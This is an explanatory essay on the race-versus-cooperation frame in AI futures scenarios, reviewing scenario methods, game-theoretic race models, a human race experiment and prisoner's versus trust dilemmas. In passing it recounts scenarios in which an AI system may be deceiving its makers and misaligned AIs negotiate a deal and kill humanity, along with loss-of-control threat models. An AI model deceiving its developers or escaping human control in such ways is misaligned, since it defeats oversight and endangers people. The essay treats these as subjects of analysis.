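# Race versus cooperation as the organising frame of AI futures scenarios

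## What is the race-or-cooperation frame, and what does it assume?

Race versus cooperation is a common way of organising stories about the future of artificial intelligence. A few rivals, usually the United States and China or the companies that build the most advanced systems, must choose between the two. If they race, each speeds up, and may take more risk, because it fears another will build more advanced AI first. If they cooperate, they limit or coordinate what they do by formal or informal agreement. In the usual telling, the race ends badly, sometimes with human extinction, and cooperation ends well.

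Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote the best-known race scenario, *AI 2027*. According to its summary, an international race to build AI far beyond the best human minds will "lead to cutting corners on safety". In July 2026, their group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends "an international deal between all major world powers" (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

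### Scenarios, axes and branch points

Both works are scenarios, which are worked-out stories of how the future could go that people use to test a plan or an expectation. According to *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a manual from the UK Government Office for Science, scenarios are not predictions, and no single one will come true, though parts of several may. Writers on AI follow that rule loosely. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*, while the AI Futures Project describes its *AI 2040* as a recommendation.

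A scenario set is several scenarios published together to cover different ways the future could go, and it necessarily leaves out most possibilities. The method in the *Toolkit* starts with at least ten important uncertainties that could turn out either way. Participants turn each into an axis, a line between two opposite outcomes. They sort the axes into two clusters that do not depend on each other, pick the two most important axes (or build a broad axis out of a cluster), and cross them to make four quadrants, each with its own story. FoAM's *2x2 uncertainty*, a guide to the same technique, also allows three axes, which make a volume, or one, which makes a line with a story at each end. The race-or-cooperation frame has one axis, with race at one end and cooperation at the other.

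Scenario writers keep only a few factors because each one they add multiplies the number of possible scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, began its 2025 set *Advanced AI Possible Futures* with 25 factors, kept nine, and treated each as a yes-or-no question. Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers, which is more scenarios than any minister will read. The team discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten groups, using a method chosen because it could handle more than two axes.

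Some of the centre's scenarios share an opening and then diverge at a branch point, the event or decision that divides one story into two or more endings. In *AI 2027*, the branch point is a committee's vote on whether to keep using an AI system that may be deceiving its makers.

### The terms these stories share

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time. Training and running them takes computing power, or compute, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of the next developer, usually measured in months.

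Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Many writers expect the step from AGI to superintelligence to come through an intelligence explosion, very fast progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) describe a loop in which AI helps engineers build better AI, which is then better at helping to build the next generation. They also note the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant idea must still go through procurement and production.

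If the loop ran fast, a lead of a few months might grow into a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The Centre for Future Generations proposes to test for such an advantage by whether AI systems can undermine nuclear deterrence, for example by greatly improving missile defence.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues other goals. Alignment is difficult because trainers reward a system's behaviour but mostly cannot see the reasons for it, and many different goals can produce the same good behaviour during training. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system, which can happen even if the system is not hostile. Rendall and colleagues describe the worry that a superintelligence could harm people as a side effect, by using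 up resources they need.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everybody in it. For example, two rivals might each go fast even though they would both prefer that both go slowly, because going slowly alone would be worse.

### Five claims in one

In its plainest form the frame runs like this. Rivals are racing to build superintelligence, the race makes it dangerous, and nobody can stop unless everybody does, so humanity's prospects depend on an agreement. That bundles five claims:

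1. There are identifiable racers.
2. They compete for one finish line.
3. They buy speed with safety.
4. Only agreement between rivals lets them slow down.
5. Agreement brings a good outcome.

Each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. The Centre for Future Generations kept nine questions that were as causally independent of one another as it could manage. One is whether the American and Chinese governments have both launched big projects to outpace each other. Another is whether at least twenty countries and regions, including the US, the EU and China, have adopted a binding limit on AI development. A third is whether anyone knows a method of alignment that still works once humans can no longer judge the AI's output. Placing a scenario on a single axis from race to cooperation settles all three questions together.

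Sources disagree about who is racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, judging by its public statements and actions. They add that the US government's repeated loosening of chip export controls is odd for a government in a race. They also think that belief in a race could make it real, because China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the US–China race as largely a fiction and the real race as one among companies based mostly in the United States. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* has one dominant American company, but its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives that company two domestic rivals only a month behind.

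The race frame assumes a finish line. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the narrative that whoever first reaches something resembling AGI wins, because they will use it for strategic gain. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that it is not obvious the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage over the losers, partly because spies might steal the lead. Competition may still be dangerous without a finish line. Two airlines, for example, can compete for decades and skimp on maintenance the whole time without either ever winning.

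The claim that speed reduces safety has the most intuitive support. Rendall and colleagues argue that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety, and that a race shortens the time for alignment research while drawing people and money away from it. *AI 2027* puts numbers on the trade-off. Its suspect system speeds up AI research 70-fold, while the more transparent one that replaces it in the slowdown ending manages 20-fold. Those numbers are guesses, and the trade-off need not be constant. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Going faster adds no immediate risk as long as the more capable firm stays below the threshold. Risk begins above it and can grow with the distance. Even a race at full speed could therefore be harmless for a while if safety work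 had a head start.

Whether rivals need an agreement to slow down depends on how high the risk of disaster is. The view that they always need one is widely held. Fortune (2026), reporting on a call that July from inside the AI companies for a slowdown, cited experts' reasoning that a company that slowed alone would risk ceding ground to less cautious rivals. Fudenberg and Koh's model compares racing with pacing, which means holding capability to the speed at which safety work advances. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At middling risk, both are. When the risk is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader who would go down with everyone else has its own reason to wait, even without a treaty.

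In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest between states for superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could count on the other to do so, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better to race whatever the other did. They want international cooperation and think it is achievable.

The last claim, that agreement brings a good outcome, tends to get the least scrutiny. An agreement can provide more time, but someone still has to use it to solve alignment. An agreement can also become less effective over time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, beyond the reach of most controls on chips.

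People who want to race accept many of these claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose June 2024 essay Rendall and colleagues discuss, urged the United States to compete hard partly so that it would have a lead to "cash in" on safety work. He accepts that there are racers, a finish line and a trade-off between speed and safety. He rejects only the claim that slowing down requires an agreement, because a country with a large enough lead could slow down without one. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the present US government would use a lead that way. Some politicians leave safety out. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who says the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. The same picture of a two-way race can therefore support a treaty or the repeal of safety rules, depending on which of the other claims a person adds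 to it.

### Slowing down is not the same as cooperating

Writers often use "cooperation" to mean "slowdown". A slowdown is development that is slower than it could be, whether or not rivals have agreed to it, and rivals can also cooperate without slowing down.

One side can slow down on its own. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess while the leading Chinese company is two months behind. Two months later, American and Chinese diplomats consider a joint pause, a merged research project and an international inspectorate, but settle on none of them.

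Partners can also cooperate while developing AI at full speed. Earlier in the same story, China's AI companies stop competing and pool their researchers' insights, data and chips in order to go faster. Two states could do the same. Merging their laboratories would end the race between them but would not determine how fast the merged laboratory worked.

Slowing AI development also doesn't mean stopping it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that a "paced" automation of AI research might still improve AI much faster than happens today. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, told Axios that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". In an introduction to the plan, Rodriguez and Cox say that decade would "still involve economic growth roughly doubling every year".

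### The cells the frame leaves empty

Whether states cooperate and whether the outcome is safe are separate questions, so their answers can combine in four ways. "Safe" here means only that humans keep control of the AI.

| | Outcome safe | Outcome not safe |
|---|---|---|
| **States cooperate** | *AI 2040*: the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use the time to make it safe. | *AI 2027*, race ending, 2029: a US–China deal hands power to a jointly designed AI, which is misaligned and kills humanity. |
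| **States do not cooperate** | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending: the American project slows alone and has an aligned AI by January 2028, with no treaty. | *AI 2027*, race ending, 2027: the US turns down China's offer of a pause and loses control of its AI. |

The frame covers the top left cell, where states agree and the outcome is safe, and the bottom right, where they don't agree and the outcome is unsafe. It tends to leave out the other two, which matter because the frame assumes that safety depends on agreement. That assumption is wrong if states can reach a safe outcome without agreeing (bottom left) or can agree and still end up with an unsafe one (top right).

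Of the examples in those two cells, the 2029 deal makes a poor case against treaties, because in the story humans had probably lost their last chance of control by the end of 2027, and the misaligned AIs proposed the terms. The Centre for Future Generations offers a less dramatic and more useful case. Its two "Diplomacy" scenarios both open with a major AI incident that sharply slows the growth of training compute. One ends as "Licensed Utopia", but in the other, "Unstable Pause", competition restarts the build-up.

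The lone slowdown succeeds under favourable conditions. The American government shuts down the projects of five trailing domestic companies and sells most of their compute to the leader. The leader's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times its Chinese rival's. The result is safe only in the table's narrow sense, because a small committee of executives and officials controls the aligned AI. A treaty with China follows in July 2028, six months after the first success on the alignment problem.

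## Why would a race make AI less safe?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the claim that racers sacrifice safety for speed its standard mathematical form, more than a decade before *AI 2027*. The paper models how much safety a team would give up to finish ahead of its rivals. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and several later models start from it and change one or two parts.

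### The 2013 model, step by step

A number of teams, n, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, because no other team finishes.

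Cutting corners matters more when μ, the range of capabilities among teams, is small. A team that drops every precaution gains one point. If capabilities run from 0 to 10, one point rarely changes the result. If they run from 0 to 0.5, the least capable team can beat the most capable one by dropping enough precautions.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad to a team as a disaster.

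Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the real position in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are then in the same position, so they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team shave a tiny amount, ε, off its safety:

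- Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth se. The expected gain is ε × se/μ.
- If it was going to win anyway, which has probability 1/n, its AI is now more likely by ε to cause a disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

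s = μ/(en),

or full safety if that number is above 1. This is the Nash equilibrium. More teams or more enmity lower it, and a wider spread of capabilities raises it.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', the same balancing gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1. Weaker teams therefore take fewer precautions than stronger ones.

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap, Δ, between the best team and the second best matters. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level lower by slightly more than Δ, which gives it an AI that works with probability of about s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the runner-up. These two values are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

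In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had chosen full safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 1.5, ignorant teams each expect a payoff of 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen full safety.

### Why knowing more can be worse

The same example gives these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
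| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 51.9% | 29.6% |

In the first row, at enmity 1, both teams choose s = 1.5/(1 × 2) = 0.75. At enmity 0.5, the formula gives 1.5, which is above the maximum, so both choose full safety.

When teams know their own capability and enmity is 1, each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability (s = x/2). The strongest possible team, with a capability of 1.5, chooses 0.75, the same level every team chose when none knew its capability. Every weaker team chooses less, taking a risk it would have no reason to take if it didn't know it was weak. The better of two randomly chosen teams has a capability of 1 on average, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

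Under full information, the risk comes from teams being close in ability. At enmity 1, the leader's safety equals the gap between them, up to a maximum of 1. The average gap between two random draws is a third of the range, here 0.5, so the risk is again about half. (It is slightly more than half because safety can't exceed 1 even when the gap does.) Two excellent teams that find out they are level will both abandon their precautions, although neither would have done so if it had known only its own ability.

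Whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous depends on enmity, because safety changes with enmity at different rates in the two formulas. With public knowledge, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 doubles the leader's safety at any given gap, up to the maximum. With private knowledge, it raises safety by only a third, from x/2 to x/1.5. So as rivals become friendlier, safety improves faster with public knowledge than with private, and in this example the two are equally dangerous at an enmity of about 0.85.

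That ordering doesn't always hold either. When capability matters a great deal, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge, even among fairly friendly teams. At μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, the risk is 3% with private knowledge and nearly 10% with public knowledge. When knowledge is private, the winner is dangerous only if its capability is low, which means every other team's must be low too, and that becomes very unlikely as μ grows. Public knowledge creates danger whenever the top two teams happen to be close in capability.

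Adding teams mostly raises the risk. With five teams instead of two, at enmity 1 and μ = 1.5, the three risks rise to 70%, 75% and 75%. The exception is a secret race in which capability matters a lot, because having more teams makes it less likely that a weak one wins.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues' model doesn't distinguish companies from governments, and no team has voters, spies or a regulator. Each team chooses its level of safety once and can't pause, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. There are no treaties, and cooperation enters only as a lower value of e or a smaller n, which in practice would mean building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might agree to move away from the equilibrium, but they don't model such an agreement.

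Enmity in the model is the ratio of how bad it is for a team to lose to a rival to how bad a disaster would be. When enmity is below 1, a disaster is strictly worse than a rival's success, and at 1 the two are equally bad. The paper excludes enmity above 1, where teams would hate each other enough to prefer a disaster, so no team in the model ever has that preference.

This matters for anyone who uses the model to discuss extinction. A person who thinks that a rival's aligned AI would be unwelcome, but that a misaligned one would kill everybody, should set e close to 0. At e = 0.1, with two teams and μ = 1.5, the risk is zero with no knowledge, about 18% with private knowledge and 6.5% with public knowledge. The nonzero risks are dreadful if human survival is at stake, but they are far below the 50% in the table. The model produces its highest figures only if the teams hate each other or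 think the disaster would be fairly mild.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, but in practice a laboratory with fewer people and less money sometimes wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the trade-off between safety and performance, reduces the players to two states, and makes winning probabilistic. Its decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning. A state that is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). With a lead of 0.5, that is 62% if m is 1 and over 99% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, as in the 2013 model.

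More decisive races are usually more dangerous. If luck settles most of the outcome, a state gains little by dropping a precaution, so it keeps it. Luck has the strongest effect on states that are equally capable, because a small cut in safety would otherwise have decided the race between them. Luck also affects whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge. With an enmity of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, public knowledge is riskier when m is above 6 and safer when m is below 6. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge at any value of m.

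A state acts on how decisive it believes the race to be, so hype about a close and certain breakthrough could reduce precautions even if the hype is wrong. Emery-Xu and his co-authors see something similar in the history of the atomic bomb. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American programme was spending heavily under strict secrecy.

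Their other cases fit less well. They use the missile race of the 1950s to show how private information misleads. American officials thought they were far behind, but by 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States responded to the supposed gap by building more missiles, but the model is about building something less carefully, and a large arsenal is weak evidence of that.

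Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests during the race, both states choose less safety, since each bears only part of the harm its own carelessness causes. Frontier AI looks more like this version, because several companies are training and releasing risky systems at once.

### When safer technology tempts racers to go faster

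*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models a race that unfolds over time. Two states advance by chance through three levels of technical knowledge. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. The most powerful version it knows how to build is also the riskiest, because the state has had the least time to study it. A state at the second level can instead deploy a weaker version that it understands better. At the third level, it has mastered the technology and no risk remains. A state therefore benefits from waiting, unless the other state deploys first.

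In this setting a safety breakthrough can make a disaster more likely. In the example with enmity 0.3 and one state ahead, both states hold off if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, and they use the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Below about 17%, both immediately deploy the most powerful version they have. If engineers cut the chance of disaster per deployment from 21% to 16%, each deployment is safer, but the overall risk rises because both states now deploy.

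Further improvements below 17% do reduce the total, because the states are already as reckless as they can be, so the harm comes from breakthroughs that stop partway. Higher enmity weakens the effect for a similar reason. Bitter rivals would have deployed anyway, so it is better that their systems are safer.

The paper advises researchers to consider holding back some incremental safety results until the work has gone far enough to reduce the danger substantially. The model gives only limited support for this advice, because the sudden jumps at 17% and 20% come partly from giving states only two or three options, and an AI laboratory can usually choose among many more. Still, the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If fear of an accident keeps a system off the market, reducing that fear will bring the system to market sooner. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for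 AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of a related model, draws the milder conclusion that technical safety research may not be enough without thought about how people deploy it.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree with the 2013 model about close races. In that model, with full information, a tie is the most dangerous position. In theirs, a close race can be safer than one with a wide gap. A laggard that hates losing, and whose crude AI has a fair chance of working, will gamble on it at once, which can push the leader into acting early too. If that laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a system it understands better. With less enmity, or a laggard too weak to have a chance, the close race is again more dangerous. Advice to help the second-placed country catch up, or to hold it back, could therefore be right or wrong depending on the level of enmity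 and the laggard's chance of success, neither of which outsiders can measure well.

### The prize and the shared damage

A racer in these models hurries because it wants to win and because it ignores most of the harm its haste does to everyone else. These two reasons call for different remedies, so it is useful to know which matters more.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Past a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each can expect to lose more than it gains from building AGI. Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026). In this model, extra resources always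 speed up development, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can improve safety because there is enough for both speed and safety.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the two motives separately. In the main calibration, three competing laboratories go from AI that can automate programming to AI that beats top scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on how much compute each may put into research would stretch that to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize first, while leaving each laboratory free to ignore the harm to others, closes more than 90% of the gap between those two risks. Removing the motives in the other order gives the contest a smaller share, and its average share over both orders is 65%.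 That average drops to 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%.

These figures are only as reliable as their inputs. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that laboratories would put half their compute into research. The contest therefore accounts for whatever part of that assumed speed the other forces can't explain. The calculation illustrates how much a prize might matter, but it isn't a reliable measure of the actual effect.

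Gan finds that openness has a very different effect from the one in the 2013 model. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule, since none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added. This is consistent with the earlier result, because learning that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to hurry, while sharing everything it knows with that rival removes the lead it was hurrying to protect. Real releases come late and leave things out, so they may show rivals how close a team is without sharing much of what it knows.

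### What people did when they played the race

All of this is deduced from assumed motives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports what people did in a game of this kind.

The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs. Each person played a company in a technology race against one anonymous competitor. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it.

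Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which would lose them everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, each player could expect about 7 units from the race if both always chose Unsafe, compared with 59 if both always chose Safe.

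People still chose Unsafe often: 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, the researchers had registered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but there was almost no difference between those groups (0.03 of a standard deviation). A separate test of each person's appetite for gambling didn't predict their choices either. The 10% group did differ from the other two, by about a third of a standard deviation, but the researchers added that group later, after seeing that people weren't behaving as their original model had predicted.

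The more interesting findings come from unplanned analyses. The strongest is that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the opponent had just chosen it. Players who opened with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence for the finding in the title is weaker. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The opposite pattern, with leaders more cautious, reaches statistical significance only in the most complex version (p = 0.048), and there it applies when both players had just chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect of position changes sign. The results would better support a title saying that copying a reckless rival drives unsafe development.

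Fernández Domingos and Han then fitted a model with four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, start Safe and copy the opponent, and start Unsafe and copy the opponent. In a simulated population, players imitate strategies that earn more and occasionally switch at random. When imitation closely follows earnings, always Unsafe is the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10%, start Unsafe and copy at 60%, and start Safe and copy at 90%.

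People's behaviour was less tidy. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) gives the model's predictions at that setting as 99%, 98% and 2% Unsafe play. The large drop comes between 60% and 90%, where the volunteers showed no change. To fit the data, the original researchers had to weaken the influence of earnings so much that people would copy a strategy earning 50 units more than another only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fitted model gets the general direction right largely by assuming that people barely respond to the payoffs.

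These volunteers can perhaps stand in for a laboratory or a government to some extent when it comes to copying a competitor. A chief executive would recognise the pressure to match a rival who speeds up, and people also reciprocate in many other experiments with repeated games. But the volunteers were playing for a couple of pounds over about 20 minutes, with no colleagues to object and no way to talk to the other side. After a setback, only the winner lost its earnings, whereas in the models above one racer's disaster harms everyone.

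The rules alone don't determine behaviour either, and identical incentives can produce very different races. When Pham and colleagues gave the same game to seven AI models, average Unsafe play in the first five rounds ranged from 17% to 83%, compared with 56% for the human players. These figures are weak evidence about strategy, though, since another model that the team tested in detail could recite the rules almost perfectly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time.

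The largest gap in the experiment's design is that nobody played the same game alone, or with a prize that didn't depend on finishing first. Only the size of the private risk varied between groups, so we can't tell how much of the Unsafe play came from racing and how much from the higher pay that Unsafe offered in every round.

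## When would rivals slow down out of self-interest?

Teams in the 2013 model can choose how careful to be, but they can't offer to slow down if the others do. Newer models add that choice. Much of the debate about these newer models is over which of two simple games the rivals are playing, because an agreement needs penalties in one and mainly trust in the other.

### Two games

In both games, two players each decide whether to race or hold back without seeing the other's choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the games with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is Player 1's payoff and the second is Player 2's.

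| Prisoner's dilemma | Player 2 holds back | Player 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the rival does. If Player 2 holds back, Player 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Player 2 races, Player 1 gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Player 2 faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. A promise to hold back doesn't change this by itself, because each player would gain by breaking it.

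| Trust dilemma | Player 2 holds back | Player 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1 races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a trust dilemma, each player prefers to hold back if the other does (a payoff of 5 against 3) and to race if the other races (1 against 0). Game theorists also call it a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. It has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Both players prefer the first, but they can still end up racing if each expects the other to.

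With the numbers in this table, a player should hold back if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to do the same. Katzke and Futerman give the same game a wider spread of payoffs: 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. This lowers the threshold to one-ninth, which is why they think inspectors would not have to catch every violation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back.

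### Which game does AI resemble?

People who favour racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a one-sided American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*). It pointed to the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan, backed by more than $53 billion, to reach superintelligence.

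That may well be true, but holding back alone is a player's worst result in both tables, so we can't tell from it which game this is. To show that AI is a prisoner's dilemma, someone would have to argue that the United States should still race after China had stopped.

Katzke and Futerman argue that even on the racers' own assumptions, a state should not race to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would let its first owner overwhelm any army, a nuclear-armed rival has a reason to attack the project's data centres before the work is finished. The rival could steal the technology instead, so good security against spies makes an attack more likely. A system that can beat every army would also be extremely dangerous to lose control of. If its makers did keep control, the few people in command could overpower their own country's institutions, which would defeat the purpose of racing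 to protect democracy.

These dangers make a race bad for both sides, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. The game becomes a trust dilemma if we also assume that states want security and don't seek dominance for its own sake. Such a state has little to gain from racing once its rival has stopped, because nobody is threatening it, whereas a state that wanted to dominate might still race.

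Even a state that only wants to survive may build superintelligence if it expects its rival to. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that China will build one if America doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous, so it builds. If its estimate for China fell to 5%, it would hold back, with no change in the technology.

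Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the trust dilemma by changing the first table in three steps. They first cut the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. There is a good argument that slowing AI would also slow alignment research, since researchers need advanced systems to study. They reply that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers get only half as long with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Next they cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. After these two changes, racing is still at least as good as holding back, whatever the rival does. The game becomes a trust dilemma only at the last step, when they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because they expect cooperation itself to reduce the risks. The conclusion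 therefore depends on how much cooperation would help, and a supporter of racing is unlikely to accept their estimate.

They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. In their final table, racing is the better choice in that case, but they add that extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival, which their numbers don't reflect.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) fits both games into one formula. In its model, built at the research organisation RAND, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to develop AGI gets A and the other gets a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both lose an amount, c, because of the extra danger. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win, but a country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival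 accelerates wins with a lower probability, x.

Accelerating against a rival that doesn't raises a country's chance of winning by 0.5 − x, and winning instead of losing is worth A − B. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and a trust dilemma if c is larger. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the left-hand side is 2. A danger that costs each country 1 gives a prisoner's dilemma, and one that costs 3 gives a trust dilemma.

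If its rival is already accelerating, a country should accelerate too, however large c is, because it will suffer c either way. This follows from the assumption that a second reckless country adds no danger beyond what the first creates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one. A country might then have a reason to slow down even if its rival did not.

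They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Each can then threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. When AGI looks distant, this threat can hold an agreement together, as long as the countries do better in the meantime by developing carefully than by both accelerating. They don't show that this condition holds. When AGI looks close, the threat is weak because few rounds remain, and the outcome again depends on whether c outweighs the advantage of being first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND analysis, also finds that adding risks that build up over time to the model, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

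*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, gives a rule for when a player should hold back if its rival does. If nobody builds superintelligence, everyone gets 0. A player who builds it alone gains W if the system is aligned and loses D if it isn't. Holding back is therefore better when the probability of disaster is above W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

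The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in this rule, because a player can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But it does affect how confident each side must be that the other will hold back. Suppose there is a 20% risk of a disaster nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a player should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do so. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71%. People who dread a Chinese victory are therefore right to want more assurance that China will hold back, even if they are wrong about the type of game.

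A reader's comment under the post questions the value of W. For someone in power who expects superintelligence to cure ageing, winning soon could mean living more or less for ever, so a disaster may not look nine times as bad as victory looks good. Two leaders who agree on the risk could therefore face different payoffs.

### A moratorium between two states

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, ask when a pause on superintelligence would serve a state's own interests. Their model has a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. A safe win is worth 1. Four quantities determine what they do:

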